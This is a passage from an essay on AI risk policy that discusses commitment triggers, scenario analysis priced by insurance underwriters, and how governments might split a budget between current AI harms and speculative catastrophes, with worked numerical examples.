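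How well a commitment works depends on the condition that triggers it. If the condition is vague, as Robert Kehoe's was for leaded petrol, the commitment may never take effect, but a precise condition covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. A sound commitment therefore names the test, the result that triggers action, the measure that follows, the deadline and an outsider who checks the result.

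### Structured scenarios

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) is about dangers that nobody has thought of. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who relies only on past events leaves out the last two groups and usually underestimates the risk.

Under one proposal, a team would write detailed scenarios of AI disasters, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process regularly. If the underwriters expected an event once in 200 years, with losses of $40 billion, it would add $200 million a year to the expected loss.

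American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. With these details, an insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in the area.

The details can also mislead. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and the underwriters independent, which may help. They also expect that pricing a far-fetched story would calm exaggerated fears.

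However, insurers know far less about what a group of escaped AI agents would do than about what buildings cost or how far caesium spreads, so their probabilities would be open to the same objections as other forecasts. The method is probably more useful for finding weak points, such as a hospital with no backup for its computers, than for calculating a total risk.

### Dividing a budget

Governments have to divide limited money between people AI is already harming and people it might harm later. Measures that help both groups should come first. A national system for reporting AI incidents, for example, would help officials count current harms and notice early signs of larger ones.

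Part of the budget should pay for research, but only on questions whose answers could change a decision. Governments have usually spent little on research into risks. According to the European Environment Agency, about 3% of the EU's €28.5 billion of research funding for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology over two decades went to studying possible hazards. Between 1992 and 2002, the US Department of Agriculture spent 1% of its $1.8 billion for biotechnology research on risks. These figures help explain why evidence about new technologies so often arrives late, though they don't show what the right share would be.

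For the rest, officials can compare what the next million dollars would achieve in each area. Suppose a government has $100 million. Spending on an observed harm saves one life per $2 million for the first $60 million, then one per $10 million, because the easiest cases come first. The government could also spend $20 million to reduce by a tenth the probability, p, of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people. That would save 10,000 × p lives on average.

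The $20 million would have to save ten lives to match the first $60 million of work on the observed harm, so p would have to be at least 0.1%. It would have to save only two lives to match the later work, so p would have to be at least 0.02%. If the best estimate of p were 0.05%, the government should spend $60 million on the observed harm, then $20 million on the possible disaster, and the last $20 million on the observed harm.

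A split like this is less sensitive to bad forecasts than an all-or-nothing choice. Any probability between 0.02% and 0.1%, a fivefold range, divides the money the same way. An estimate outside that range would change which spending comes first, but with these numbers the government could still afford the $60 million for the observed harm.

The comparison becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose human extinction has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and a project has a 1% chance of preventing it. With eight billion people alive, the project would save 80 lives on average, and valuing each life at $2 million would justify spending $160 million on it. But both probabilities are guesses, and if the project's chance of success were really 0.01%, it would save less than one life on average. A legislature can protect itself against such errors by capping what it spends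 on projects that nobody can test, though the size of the cap is a political choice.

It may also make sense to set a minimum level of spending for each kind of risk. People harmed by AI today have a claim to help that doesn't depend on forecasts, and the possible victims of a future disaster can't lobby for themselves. Officials can check the spending on observed harms against each year's injuries. Spending on evidence-light risks will usually have no visible result even when it works, so officials should check each year whether research has narrowed the estimates and whether new safeguards have held up in independent tests.
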